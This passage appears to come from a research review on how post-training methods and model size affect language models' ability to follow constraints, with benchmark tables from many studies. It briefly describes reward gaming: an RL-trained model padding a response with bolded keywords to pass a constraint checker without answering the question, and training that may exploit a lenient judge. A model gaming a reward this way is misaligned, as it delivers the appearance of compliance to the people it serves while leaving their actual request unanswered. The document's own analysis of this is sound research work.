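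To make the DPO pairs, the researchers collected responses from five other models. The preferred response in each pair met every constraint in the prompt, and the rejected one broke at least one. These pairs therefore rewarded compliance explicitly, unlike the general pairs for Olmo Think. The table gives strict scores on IFEval and on IFBench, their new benchmark of constraint types that IFEval doesn't contain.

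| Starting point | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored 9 to 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval, but only 1 to 3 points higher on IFBench. The IFBench gaps are too small to support a firm conclusion, since the benchmark has only 300 prompts.

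The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the responses used in training. DPO used a fixed set of responses from other models, whereas GRPO used new responses that the model itself generated at each step. DPO on pairs of the model's own responses might have closed some of the gap. Still, the results clearly favour RLVR over DPO as the two methods are usually applied.

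### RLVR without the earlier stages

Pyatkin and colleagues also applied RLVR directly to base models, without SFT or preference training first. This shouldn't have worked if compliance depended on either of those stages. The table compares the results with those of RLVR on post-trained models. The Tülu model in the table was trained from Llama 3.1 8B with SFT and DPO before RLVR.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
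|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | not tested | 88.2 | not tested | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | not tested | 87.8 | not tested | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, base | not tested | 70.4 | not tested | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2, instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

Models scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points lower on IFEval when RLVR started from the base model instead of the post-trained version. After RLVR, the Llama and Qwen base models scored well above what the post-trained versions had scored before it. High compliance therefore does not require a separate instruction-tuning stage or human preference data.

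The base models may already have seen instructions paired with good responses, because some developers now put such examples into the later part of pretraining, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. The choice between OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 also mattered much more than whether training began from the base or the instruct version. OLMo 2 finished more than 13 points behind in both cases.

On IFBench, the models trained from base versions scored 2.0 to 9.5 points higher than those trained from post-trained versions. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this to the template they used for the base models, which encouraged them to reason before answering. That is plausible, but the starting models also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

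A model can follow constraints very well and still be a poor assistant. After RLVR starting from the base model, Qwen2.5-7B won only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and solved 15.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems. The Tülu model scored 21.3% and 83.2% after RLVR, but its AlpacaEval score had been 33.5% before, so even this model had become less helpful in general.

This happens because the reward comes from a program that checks the constraints but not whether the response answers the question. In one prompt, a flower shop wanted to know how much to cut its prices to maximise profit. The prompt also required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted passages. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never worked out the price.

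To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. If a response had earned some reward V from the constraint check, they changed its final reward to

- V + 1 if the reward model scored it above 7
- V − 0.5 if the reward model scored it 7 or lower

With this rule, the Tülu model kept its AlpacaEval score at 31.6%, but reached only 86.1 on IFEval and about 30 on IFBench. The preference signal kept the answers useful but made the model somewhat less compliant. Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they used reinforcement learning on constraints alone, and avoided most of it by mixing in other tasks.

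### Constraints that were not in the training data

A model with a high IFEval score may have learned to follow constraints in general, or only the 25 types that IFEval tests. Lambert and colleagues built their constraint data around those 25 types. Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFBench to tell these possibilities apart. It adds 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, to real user requests.

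The 8B Tülu model scored 82.4 on IFEval after all three of its original training stages, but only 28.9 on IFBench. Part of this gap exists because many IFBench constraints would be hard even for a model that had practised them, so the low score doesn't prove that the model had merely memorised the IFEval constraint types.

For their own RLVR training, Pyatkin and colleagues used the IFEval types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The table shows how the Tülu model's scores changed on four categories of IFBench constraint.

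| Category | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

RLVR generalises to constraints that were not in training, at least when they draw on related skills. The researchers wrote the 29 new training types to cover basic skills such as counting, copying and formatting, which IFBench also tests. We can't assume that RLVR also generalises to requests like "write this so that a child would enjoy it", which no simple program can check.

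Some of their other experiments show where training does not transfer. Removing all the length constraints or all the keyword constraints from training lowered IFEval scores noticeably, but removing the constraints on capital letters or on format made little difference. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the exact range.

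Longer reinforcement learning can also improve compliance substantially. Ettinger and colleagues first released the 32B Olmo Think model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, when it scored 89.0 on IFEval and 47.6 on IFBench. After they extended training to 2,300 steps, it scored 93.8 and 68.1. The model size and training prompts stayed the same, so the 20-point gain on IFBench, which tests constraint types not seen in training, came from the additional steps. Scores were still improving when training stopped.

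### Requirements that the reward leaves out

More post-training can also make compliance worse, as GPT-5.1's lower score on ContractBench suggested. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how this happens in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. They trained a model with about 32 billion parameters for English and eight Indian languages, then applied GRPO to mathematics, multiple-choice questions, tool use and structured output such as JSON. The table shows the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint before and after reinforcement learning.

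| Benchmark | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 66.36 | 82.81 |
| IFBench | 21.67 | 44.33 |
| IFEval-Hindi | 52.71 | 50.59 |
| IndicIFEval, translated prompts | 37.51 | 49.87 |
| IndicIFEval, native prompts | 40.52 | 33.05 |

The score on English IFEval rose by 16 points, although none of the four tasks rewarded word limits or similar constraints. After reinforcement learning, the model put its answer in the box that the grader checks for 4,612 of 5,000 mathematics problems, up from 2,911 before. This increase accounts for over 80% of its improvement on that test.

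The small drop in Hindi could be due to chance. The larger drop on native prompts is also uncertain, since other evaluations of the same trained model gave scores as different as 28.66 and 63.88. Question answering gives much stronger evidence. The share of Indian-language questions answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

No task rewarded the model for using the requested language, and English responses happened to earn more reward on average. The model probably hadn't lost its ability in the Indian languages, because the answers it still gave in the right script were more accurate than before. However, those answers may have been to easier questions.

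In a separate run starting from the same SFT model, Raj and colleagues rewarded the model for answering in the right script and added a set of Indic constraint tasks. Its score on native prompts rose to 60.00, and its English IFEval score rose to 86.88. Because they changed several things at once, these gains can't be attributed to the language reward alone. They also found that rewarding only Indian scripts taught the model to answer English prompts in those scripts, so they had to include English examples.

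They then trained this second model using a language model's ratings of how helpful its responses were. This is close to RLHF, except that language models supplied the preferences. Scores rose on several knowledge and coding tests but fell by 24 to 38 points on tasks that required a short phrase copied from a passage. The model still found the phrase about as often, but now put it in a sentence. This is the clearest case here of training on general preferences making a model worse at answering in the required form.

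### Training models to reason

Reasoning training usually rewards a correct final answer, so compliance with constraints on form can suffer in the same way. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three checkable constraints added. The most compliant model, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in only 50.7% of its responses. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained by reinforcement learning from a base model, solved 65.5% of the problems without constraints, but when constraints were added it met all of them in only 15.5% of its responses. RLVR from a base model evidently doesn't produce compliance unless the reward depends on it.

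Fu and colleagues also found that reasoning models scored lower on IFEval than the corresponding instruct models. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for one such pair, both made from the 32B Qwen2.5 base model. Qwen's instruct version scored 81.9 on IFEval and 36.7 on IFBench, while a version that DeepSeek tuned on the reasoning of its R1 model scored 78.7 and 23.8.

These comparisons mix the effects of training and of writing out long reasoning before the answer. Reasoning can reduce compliance even when the training is unchanged. In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when prompted to reason step by step. Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer, and found that limiting its length improved compliance but made the models worse at mathematics.

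Senthil Kumar isolated the effect of reasoning more cleanly by switching it on and off in the same models. Reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points, but raised those of three out of four Hunyuan models and left the fourth unchanged. For each Qwen3 model, 10 to 20% of prompts switched between passing and failing, but switches in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Reasoning improved results by 5.3 points on constraints that involve counting or planning a whole answer, and worsened them by 8.5 points on those that require an exact local form. Much of that loss seems to come from changes in the length of the final answer, because the loss fell to about 2 points when he compared only answers of similar length.

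*Apertus 1.5* (2026) turned reasoning off during reinforcement learning to improve instruction following, partly because of findings like these. But Olmo 3 shows that a reasoning model can comply very well if its training rewards compliance. The 32B Think model scored 5 points higher than the 32B Instruct model on IFEval and 28 points higher on IFBench.

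## How far size limits models that have been trained to comply

The 32B Olmo 3 Think model was still getting better at following constraints when its developers stopped training it, so its final score is a lower limit on what a network of that size can do. Any low score may likewise reflect a model's training rather than its size.

When models trained to follow instructions break a constraint, it is mainly because they carry out the request incorrectly rather than miss it. Size should matter most for this kind of failure.

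### Constraints in children's stories

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) looked for the smallest language model that could write coherent English. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would know, then trained small models from scratch on the stories. In one version of the data, TinyStories-Instruct, a random selection of instructions comes before each story. These instructions can list words or a sentence to include, name features such as dialogue or a bad ending, or summarize the plot.

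These models learned by ordinary next-token prediction, with no separate post-training. Every story in their training text matched the instructions that came before it, so pretraining taught them to follow instructions, as instruction tuning would.

Eldan and Li tested the models on 50 new sets of instructions. GPT-4 graded each story out of 10 on how well it followed the instructions and on whether the plot made sense. The table shows the results for models with eight layers, the processing steps that text passes through.

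| Parameters | Following instructions | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.34 | 4.40 |
| 2.5 million | 6.87 | 6.16 |
| 8.3 million | 7.92 | 7.23 |
| 28 million | 8.05 | 7.26 |

GPT-4's own stories scored 9.31 and 8.26. Most of the improvement with size came below 8.3 million parameters, which is less than 0.01% of GPT-3's parameter count. In one example, the 28M model had to write about a cat who starts shivering during a trick and gets a hug from her friends. The story had to include the words "perform", "cold" and "beautiful" and a sentence given in the prompt. The model's story met all of these requirements.

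The models could also follow combinations of instructions they hadn't seen in training. Eldan and Li removed every training example that had both a plot summary and a list of required words. In the example they give, a 33M-parameter model trained on the remaining data still followed both.

The number of layers mattered as well as the number of parameters. No single-layer model scored above 6.09, not even one with 21 million parameters, while the 2.5M model with eight layers scored 6.87. Eldan and Li suggest that following instructions depends heavily on attention, the mechanism that lets a model use information from earlier in the text, and a model with one layer can apply it only once.

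These results show that a model that only has to write simple stories needs very little capacity to include a few given words or a given sentence, but not that an 8M-parameter model could do the same on any topic. GPT-2 models trained on ordinary web text wrote much less consistent stories, even with 774 million parameters, and Eldan and Li suspect that the variety of such text overwhelms small models. GPT-4 gave one grade for all the instructions together, so we don't know how often the models followed each kind. None of the instructions limited length or required counting.

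### Models of about 1 billion parameters

For general-purpose models, the most useful comparison comes from Liquid AI, which develops small models for phones and laptops. It tested its LFM2.5-1.2B against post-trained models of similar size from other developers.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 86.23 | 47.33 |
| Granite-4.0-h-1b | 80.08 | 24.93 |
| Granite-4.0-1b | 79.61 | 21.00 |
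| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.68 | 21.33 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.25 | 20.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.37 | 15.93 |

The best and worst of these models differ by 34 points on IFEval but are almost the same size, so size explains almost none of the gap. Liquid AI pretrained LFM2.5-1.2B on 28 trillion tokens, then used supervised tuning, preference training and several stages of reinforcement learning. The models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so we can't attribute the whole gap to post-training.

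The other five models score from 52 to 80 on IFEval but only from 16 to 25 on IFBench. Some developers may have trained their models mainly on the constraint types in IFEval, which would help less with the new types in IFBench.

Liquid AI's IFEval score is the average of the strict and loose scores at both the prompt and instruction levels, which is higher than the strict prompt-level score alone. Calculated the same way, GPT-4's result in the original IFEval paper would be 81.3 instead of 76.9. A 1.2B model has therefore overtaken the 2023 version of GPT-4 on this benchmark, though IFEval was new when GPT-4 was tested and developers have since had years to train for it.

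Training has also improved compliance in even smaller models. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* compares two generations of a 350-million-parameter model. From the older to the newer, the IFEval score rose from 64.96 to 76.96 and the IFBench score from 18.20 to 40.69. The newer model scored well above the 1B models from Google and Meta.

Between the generations, Liquid AI extended pretraining from 10 to 28 trillion tokens and added large-scale reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. But the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, hardly moved, from 19.29 to 20.01. If the extra pretraining had made the model more capable in general, we would expect that score to rise too, so reinforcement learning probably caused most of the gain in compliance.

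### A score that users could not reproduce

Published scores for small models can be unreliable. *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025) describes the ability of Google's 270-million-parameter model to follow instructions as strong for its size. Google reported an IFEval score of 51.2 for the model.

On the model's Hugging Face discussion page, a user reported getting only 20 to 27% over several runs. Less random sampling raised this to 27.9%. Another user got 37.7% with loose scoring by instruction, the most generous of IFEval's four scores. Their results on three other benchmarks were within a point of the official figures, so a general fault in the setup seems unlikely. Google replied that it had passed the discrepancy to its engineers.

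The disputed scores for this one model differ by 24 to 31 points, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst models in Liquid AI's table. Comparisons are more reliable when one team tests every model in the same way, as Liquid AI did, although it had an obvious interest in the result because it was comparing its own product with competitors'.

### Training a small model to produce JSON

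Liquid AI's *IFStruct* tests structured output. A typical prompt asks for three poetry anthologies in JSON, with a fixed set of fields, a type for each field and a number of poems within a given range. Half of the prompts describe their requirements in conversational prose, sometimes with changes of mind. The checker evaluates only structure, and a response must meet every structural requirement to pass.

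Liquid AI used GRPO to train the 350M model on separate examples of the same task, which raised its score from 21.10 to 44.90. Training started from the released model, which had already been post-trained, so the gain shows the effect of extra, targeted training, not the difference from a base model. The table includes two other tests of structured output, StructEval and the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB).

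| Model | IFStruct | StructEval | SOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-350M | 21.10 | 43.80 | 56.07 |
| LFM2.5-350M, after targeted training | 44.90 | 45.99 | 68.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.25 | 72.75 | 81.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.75 | 78.06 | 85.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.90 | 80.21 | 85.12 |

After this training, the 350M model scored higher on IFStruct than Qwen3.5-4B, which is more than ten times its size. But Qwen3.5-4B was still far ahead on the other two tests, and the small model's StructEval score had risen by only 2 points. Scores on both of those tests also depend on content, which targeted training on form wouldn't improve much.

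More than half of the Liquid AI model's IFStruct responses still failed. Its size could be the limit, but Liquid AI reports only one training run, so we don't know whether more training would have helped. *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026) reports a score of 85.49 for Liquid AI's newer 2.6B model, compared with 78.50 for Qwen3.5-9B. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, the score more than doubled between 4B and 9B, and the ContractBench score jumped from zero between the same two sizes.

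### Many rules in one prompt

Most IFEval prompts have one to three constraints, but the instructions for a commercial chatbot may contain dozens. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, an exact first word, an exact closing sentence and no exclamation marks. Each of the others required or banned a word. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

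| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

With 120 rules, no model wrote a perfect essay. One mistake is enough to fail, so the models may still have followed most of the rules. Even with 80 rules, a model that followed each one 95% of the time, independently, would write a perfect essay less than 2% of the time.

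Even so, the models did worse than a constant error rate would predict. If Claude Sonnet 5 has a 93.8% chance of following all 10 rules, its chance of following all 40 should be 0.938⁴, or about 77%, but its actual rate was 23.8%. The extra rules were not harder, since most of the difficult ones were among the five that appeared in every prompt. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the rules compete, since each required word uses up part of a limited word count.

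The collapse at 80 rules is poor evidence about size because every model scored close to zero, which hides any difference between them. Anthropic and Google also don't publish the sizes of their Claude and Gemini models, and the two Qwen models are too close in size to show a trend. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points but lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. Some of the failures therefore depended on where the rules appeared rather than on how many the model could handle.

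### Constraints on separate sections

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) gave models partial credit, which makes the effect of additional constraints easier to see. Each model wrote a document from an outline. Most constraints applied to one section, such as writing it in German or using "tournament" at least three times. A program checked some constraints, and a language model judged others, such as whether a section covered a required topic.

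The table shows scores on short documents with the fewest and the most constraints, where 1 is perfect. Some sections kept the same number of constraints while the rest of the document gained more. The last column gives the average change in these sections' scores for each of the three steps from "fewest" to "most", and includes results from long documents.

| Model | Fewest | Most | Change per step (%) |
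|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) | 0.95 | 0.92 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion) | 0.89 | 0.81 | −1.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.84 | 0.71 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.58 | −4.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.47 | −5.5 |

The smaller open models lost much more than the very large ones, even in sections that hadn't changed. We would expect this if keeping track of many constraints requires capacity. But the models also differ in age and training, and gpt-oss-20b beat the larger Qwen3-32B at every level of difficulty.

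The advantage of stronger models almost disappeared when the prompt had no outline and every constraint applied to the whole document. GPT-5.5's average fell from 0.96 to 0.71, while GPT-5 nano's rose from 0.59 to 0.71. These prompts had far fewer constraints, and most models still did worse on them when Goldstein and colleagues compared only prompts with ten or fewer. The scope of a constraint can therefore matter as much as the number of constraints. Some of the prompts may also have been impossible to satisfy fully, because the software that generated them didn't check whether a task's constraints conflicted.

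The same experiment is good evidence that training can compensate for size. Goldstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning on similar tasks to train Qwen2.5-7B, which already followed instructions fairly well. Its average score over all ten sets of prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.82. Without this training, Qwen3-32B averaged 0.67 and Claude Fable 5 0.83. The 7B model was therefore not close to the limit of its capacity when it met fewer than half of the constraints.

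Training Qwen3-32B on a mixture of these tasks raised its average to about 0.91 and narrowed its gap with the larger model from 25 points to about 9, without adding any parameters. The two models come from different generations and only the larger one reasons before answering, so we can't attribute the remaining gap to size alone.

However, the language model that judged the final documents also supplied part of the reward during training, so some of the improvement may come from learning what this judge accepts. In a check against human ratings, the judge accepted 45 of 78 responses that people had marked as failures.

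The training also transferred poorly, raising the 7B model's IFEval score by only 1.1 points and its IFBench score by 0.8. Training on IFBench-style constraints instead added 16 points on IFBench but less than 3 on the document tasks. A small model can evidently learn either kind of compliance, but training on one improves the other only slightly.

### Constraints combined with a question

A simple instruction becomes harder when the model must first work something out. In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions, but to change the answer before writing it. For example, some instructions were to write the correct answer backwards, add one to it if it was a number, or sort the incorrect options. The models could reason before answering.

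The table compares the model's accuracy when it only had to give the letter of the correct option with its average accuracy on the harder instructions. The last column shows how much of the original accuracy the model lost.

| Model | Letter only | With harder instructions | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.36 | 0.03 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.24 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.79 | 0.48 | 39.9 |
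| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.51 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.19 | 67.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.79 | 0.38 | 52.5 |

Whether the loss shrinks with size depends on how we measure it. In points, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 33 and the 72B model lost 30, which is nearly the same. But the small model had only 36 points to lose. If a model has to know the answer and then change it correctly, its score should be roughly

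P(correct) = P(knows the answer) × P(changes it correctly)

On this view, the percentage loss is the better measure. The second probability rises from about 10% for the 1.5B model to 63% for the 72B model, so larger models were better at both answering the question and carrying out the instruction.

Most of this improvement came before 32B. For Llama-3.1-405B, Murthy and colleagues report a loss of 41.0%, which would be a clear improvement on the 70B model. However, the losses for their five instruction categories average about 49%, so the published figure may be a mistake and the real improvement may be small.

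Changing the letters of an answer was difficult even for large models. Qwen2.5-72B lost 50 points on these instructions, compared with 25 on changes to numbers. This may be partly because models read and write tokens, which don't directly show how a word is spelled. Even the strongest models also lost accuracy when an instruction didn't apply and they should have left the answer alone, for example when they were told to add one to a numerical answer but the answer was a word.

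This is the clearest evidence that size matters among trained models, because the trend appears in every family Murthy and colleagues tested. But they didn't train any of the models on these instructions. Given the gains from targeted training on IFStruct and LIFT, we can't assume that a 1.5B model would stay at 3% with similar training.

### Learning from stronger models

Developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, but this may work less well when the gap in ability is wide. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained instruct models of different sizes on either short solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems or long ones with extended reasoning. The 1.5B Qwen2.5 model scored 7.1 points lower after training on the long solutions than on the short ones, while the 32B model scored 13.7 points higher.

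The size of the teacher had a similar but weaker effect. A 0.5B model scored 3.5 points higher with solutions from a 3B teacher than with those from a 72B teacher, whereas a 7B model scored 6.6 points higher with the larger teacher. The choice of teacher made little difference for 3B models.

Li and colleagues attribute small models' trouble with long solutions to limited capacity, similar to the FLAN paper's explanation of why instruction tuning harmed its small models. But a 1.5B model that specialized in mathematics had less trouble with them, so prior knowledge matters too. Training the 3B Qwen model on one long solution for every four short ones raised its score to 45.9, from 43.4 with short solutions alone. The small model could therefore learn from difficult material when most of its examples were easier.

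These tests suggest that training models of every size on the same data may put small models at a disadvantage, even though it looks like the fairest comparison. All of the tests were in mathematics, however, so they don't show that small models have the same difficulty learning constraints.

### Which constraints depend on size

Liquid AI's LFM2.5 family makes it possible to compare models of different sizes from the same developer. The scores for the smallest model come from Interfaze's *LFM2.5 230M*, a copy of Liquid AI's description of that model. Multi-IF extends IFEval to multi-turn conversations in several languages.

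| Parameters | IFEval | IFBench | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 million | 71.71 | 38.40 | 37.70 |
| 350 million | 76.96 | 40.69 | 44.92 |
| 1.2 billion | 86.23 | 47.33 | 60.98 |
| 2.6 billion | not given | 59.17 | 80.07 |

Between 230 million and 1.2 billion parameters, scores rose by 15 points on IFEval and 9 on IFBench, but by 23 on Multi-IF. The 2.6 billion parameter model was trained differently, so its further gains can't be attributed to size.

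For simple constraints in a single request, such as including a word or using a fixed format, training seems to be the main limit above a few hundred million parameters. The 230M model scored higher on IFEval than a Llama 3.2 model with about five times as many parameters. Size matters more when the model also has to answer a difficult question, keep track of a conversation or satisfy many constraints in a long document. But even for long documents, targeted training closed most of the gap between a 7B and a 32B model.

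Following 80 rules without a mistake can't yet be placed in either group, because none of the models could do it reliably and nobody has reported training models of several sizes on this task to see which improve.

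## Prompts that conflict with what the model learned in pretraining

A response can satisfy an ordinary constraint by accident. This is much less likely when the constraint requires something improbable given the pretraining text, such as a famous saying with the wrong ending. A model that ignores this constraint will write the usual ending and fail.

These conflict tests also show that a larger model size can help or hurt prompt following. A larger model may be better at working out what the prompt asks for, but it has also learned the usual ending more thoroughly, so it has a stronger tendency to produce that ending.

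### Negated prompts

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, tested whether models follow prompts that reverse the usual task. They wrote two prompts for each of nine datasets covering commonsense reasoning, sentence completion and question answering. For example, one prompt instructed the model to give the correct answer to a question, and the other to give an incorrect answer.

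The base models were OPT and GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Larger base models did better on the original prompts but worse on the negated ones. The post-trained models T0 and InstructGPT did slightly better than the base models on negated prompts, but also got worse with size.

For the base models, the average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every size. A model that picks the same option for both prompts is right once and wrong once, so this average suggests that the models mostly ignored the negation. The more often such a model picks the correct answer when asked for it, the more often it will also pick it when asked for an incorrect one. This would explain the falling scores even if the larger models were no worse at noticing the word "incorrect".

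Training small OPT models on negated prompts raised their scores on those prompts but lowered their scores on the original prompts by about as much. The models had probably learned to choose wrong answers regardless of what the prompt asked for. Three 13-year-olds who tried samples of the tasks beat the best method by 31.3 points on average.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, found that the trend can reverse. They gave four model families negated questions with two possible answers. When the prompt contained only the question and the options, three of the four families got worse with size. When it also contained worked examples with reasoning, all four improved with size.

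They explain this by splitting the task into answering the original question and recognizing the negation. In a simplified version of their account, a is the probability of answering the original question correctly, and u is the probability of acting on the negation. If the two are independent, the expected score is

ua + (1 − u)(1 − a)

Suppose a model acts on the negation in a prompt 20% of the time. As its accuracy on the original questions rises from 60% to 90%, its score on the negated questions falls from 44% to 26%. If it acts on the negation 80% of the time, the same improvement raises the score from 56% to 74%. Getting better at the original questions therefore lowers the score on the negated ones unless the model acts on the negation at least half the time.

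In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, question answering improved steadily with model size, while recognition of negation stayed low and then rose sharply. This rise came at a smaller size when the prompt was more helpful, and also in a GPT-3 series with further training. Training and prompting can therefore determine whether extra size helps or hurts. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues in which larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Only instruction tuning seemed to ease the problem.

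Current models still have trouble with negation, but larger ones now seem to handle it better. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They measured how often a model that answered the first question correctly gave a different answer to the second. Gemma 3 did so in 39.1% of cases at 4B, 47.4% at 12B and 62.6% at 27B. This measure excludes pairs where the model got the first question wrong, so it avoids the arithmetic that lowered the larger models' scores in the 2022 experiment.

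Even Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in only 60.3% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 48.0%. Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident an open model was in its original answer, the more likely it was to keep that answer after the negation. Strong habits therefore seem to make compliance harder, although the larger Gemma models did better overall. All eight models were post-trained, so the study doesn't show how much of their success came from post-training.

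### Tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 entries, 11 won prizes. In four of the winning tasks, a simple instruction conflicts with a strong habit of the model.

| Task | Example request | Compliant answer | Habitual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "prios" | prios | priors |
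| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
| Redefine | Treat π as 462 and give its first digit | 4 | 3 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Continue A, B, A, B, A with an unexpected ending | A | B |

On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the mistake as instructed, while larger ones corrected it more often. On Memo Trap, almost every model family got worse with size, and GPT-4 scored lower than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. They call a model larger if it was trained with more computation, so these trends may reflect extra training text as well as extra parameters.

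Post-training had mixed effects. The decline on Resisting Correction was steeper in Anthropic's RLHF models and in OpenAI models fine-tuned on highly rated outputs. This is surprising for models trained to follow instructions, although Anthropic's models were designed for a dialogue format that the test didn't use. Among the larger models, only two versions of GPT-4 and the same fine-tuned OpenAI models got any Pattern Match Suppression examples right.

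Some of the downward trends reversed at larger sizes. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested all 11 tasks on PaLM, a family of base models with up to 540 billion parameters. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on the other four, including Redefine and Pattern Match Suppression. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on all four, so the largest models had some ability to override what they had learned in pretraining, though the 540B model was often no better than the 1B model.

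All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and found that scores mostly stayed level or improved with longer reasoning. It varied the amount of reasoning, not model size, so it doesn't show whether larger models still do worse.

### Flipped and arbitrary labels

Few-shot prompts can also conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. Suppose a prompt labels the review "A wonderful film" as negative and "A waste of time" as positive, then asks for the label of a new review. To follow the examples, the model has to use each label to mean its opposite. In a second version, the labels are "foo" and "bar", which have no relevant meaning, so the model can only learn how to use them from the examples.

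In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran both tests with 16 examples per label. They scored the flipped test against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would get close to 0% and one that guessed would get 50%.

When the examples in the prompt flipped the meanings of the labels, small models mostly kept using the normal meanings, while some large ones followed the examples. PaLM's lowest score, measured against the normal meanings, was 31%, so it used the flipped ones in more than two-thirds of cases. The PaLM models had the same training data and differed only in size, so they are good evidence that size helps models follow such examples. Their instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, never used the flipped meanings more often than chance, even at 540 billion parameters.

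This is the clearest case in which size helps and instruction tuning hurts. However, tuning helped when the labels were "foo" and "bar". The 8B Flan-PaLM model scored 9.6 points higher than the 8B base model and almost matched the 62B base model. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning improved learning from examples but strengthened the use of prior knowledge even more.

The results from OpenAI's models are harder to interpret. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to chance with flipped labels, even though the model has 175 billion parameters. Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore group it with the small models, which makes their claim that only large models can follow flipped labels partly circular. The post-trained model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so post-training doesn't always prevent a model from following flipped labels. But OpenAI hadn't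 published the size of text-davinci-002, which may not have come from the same base model as GPT-3.

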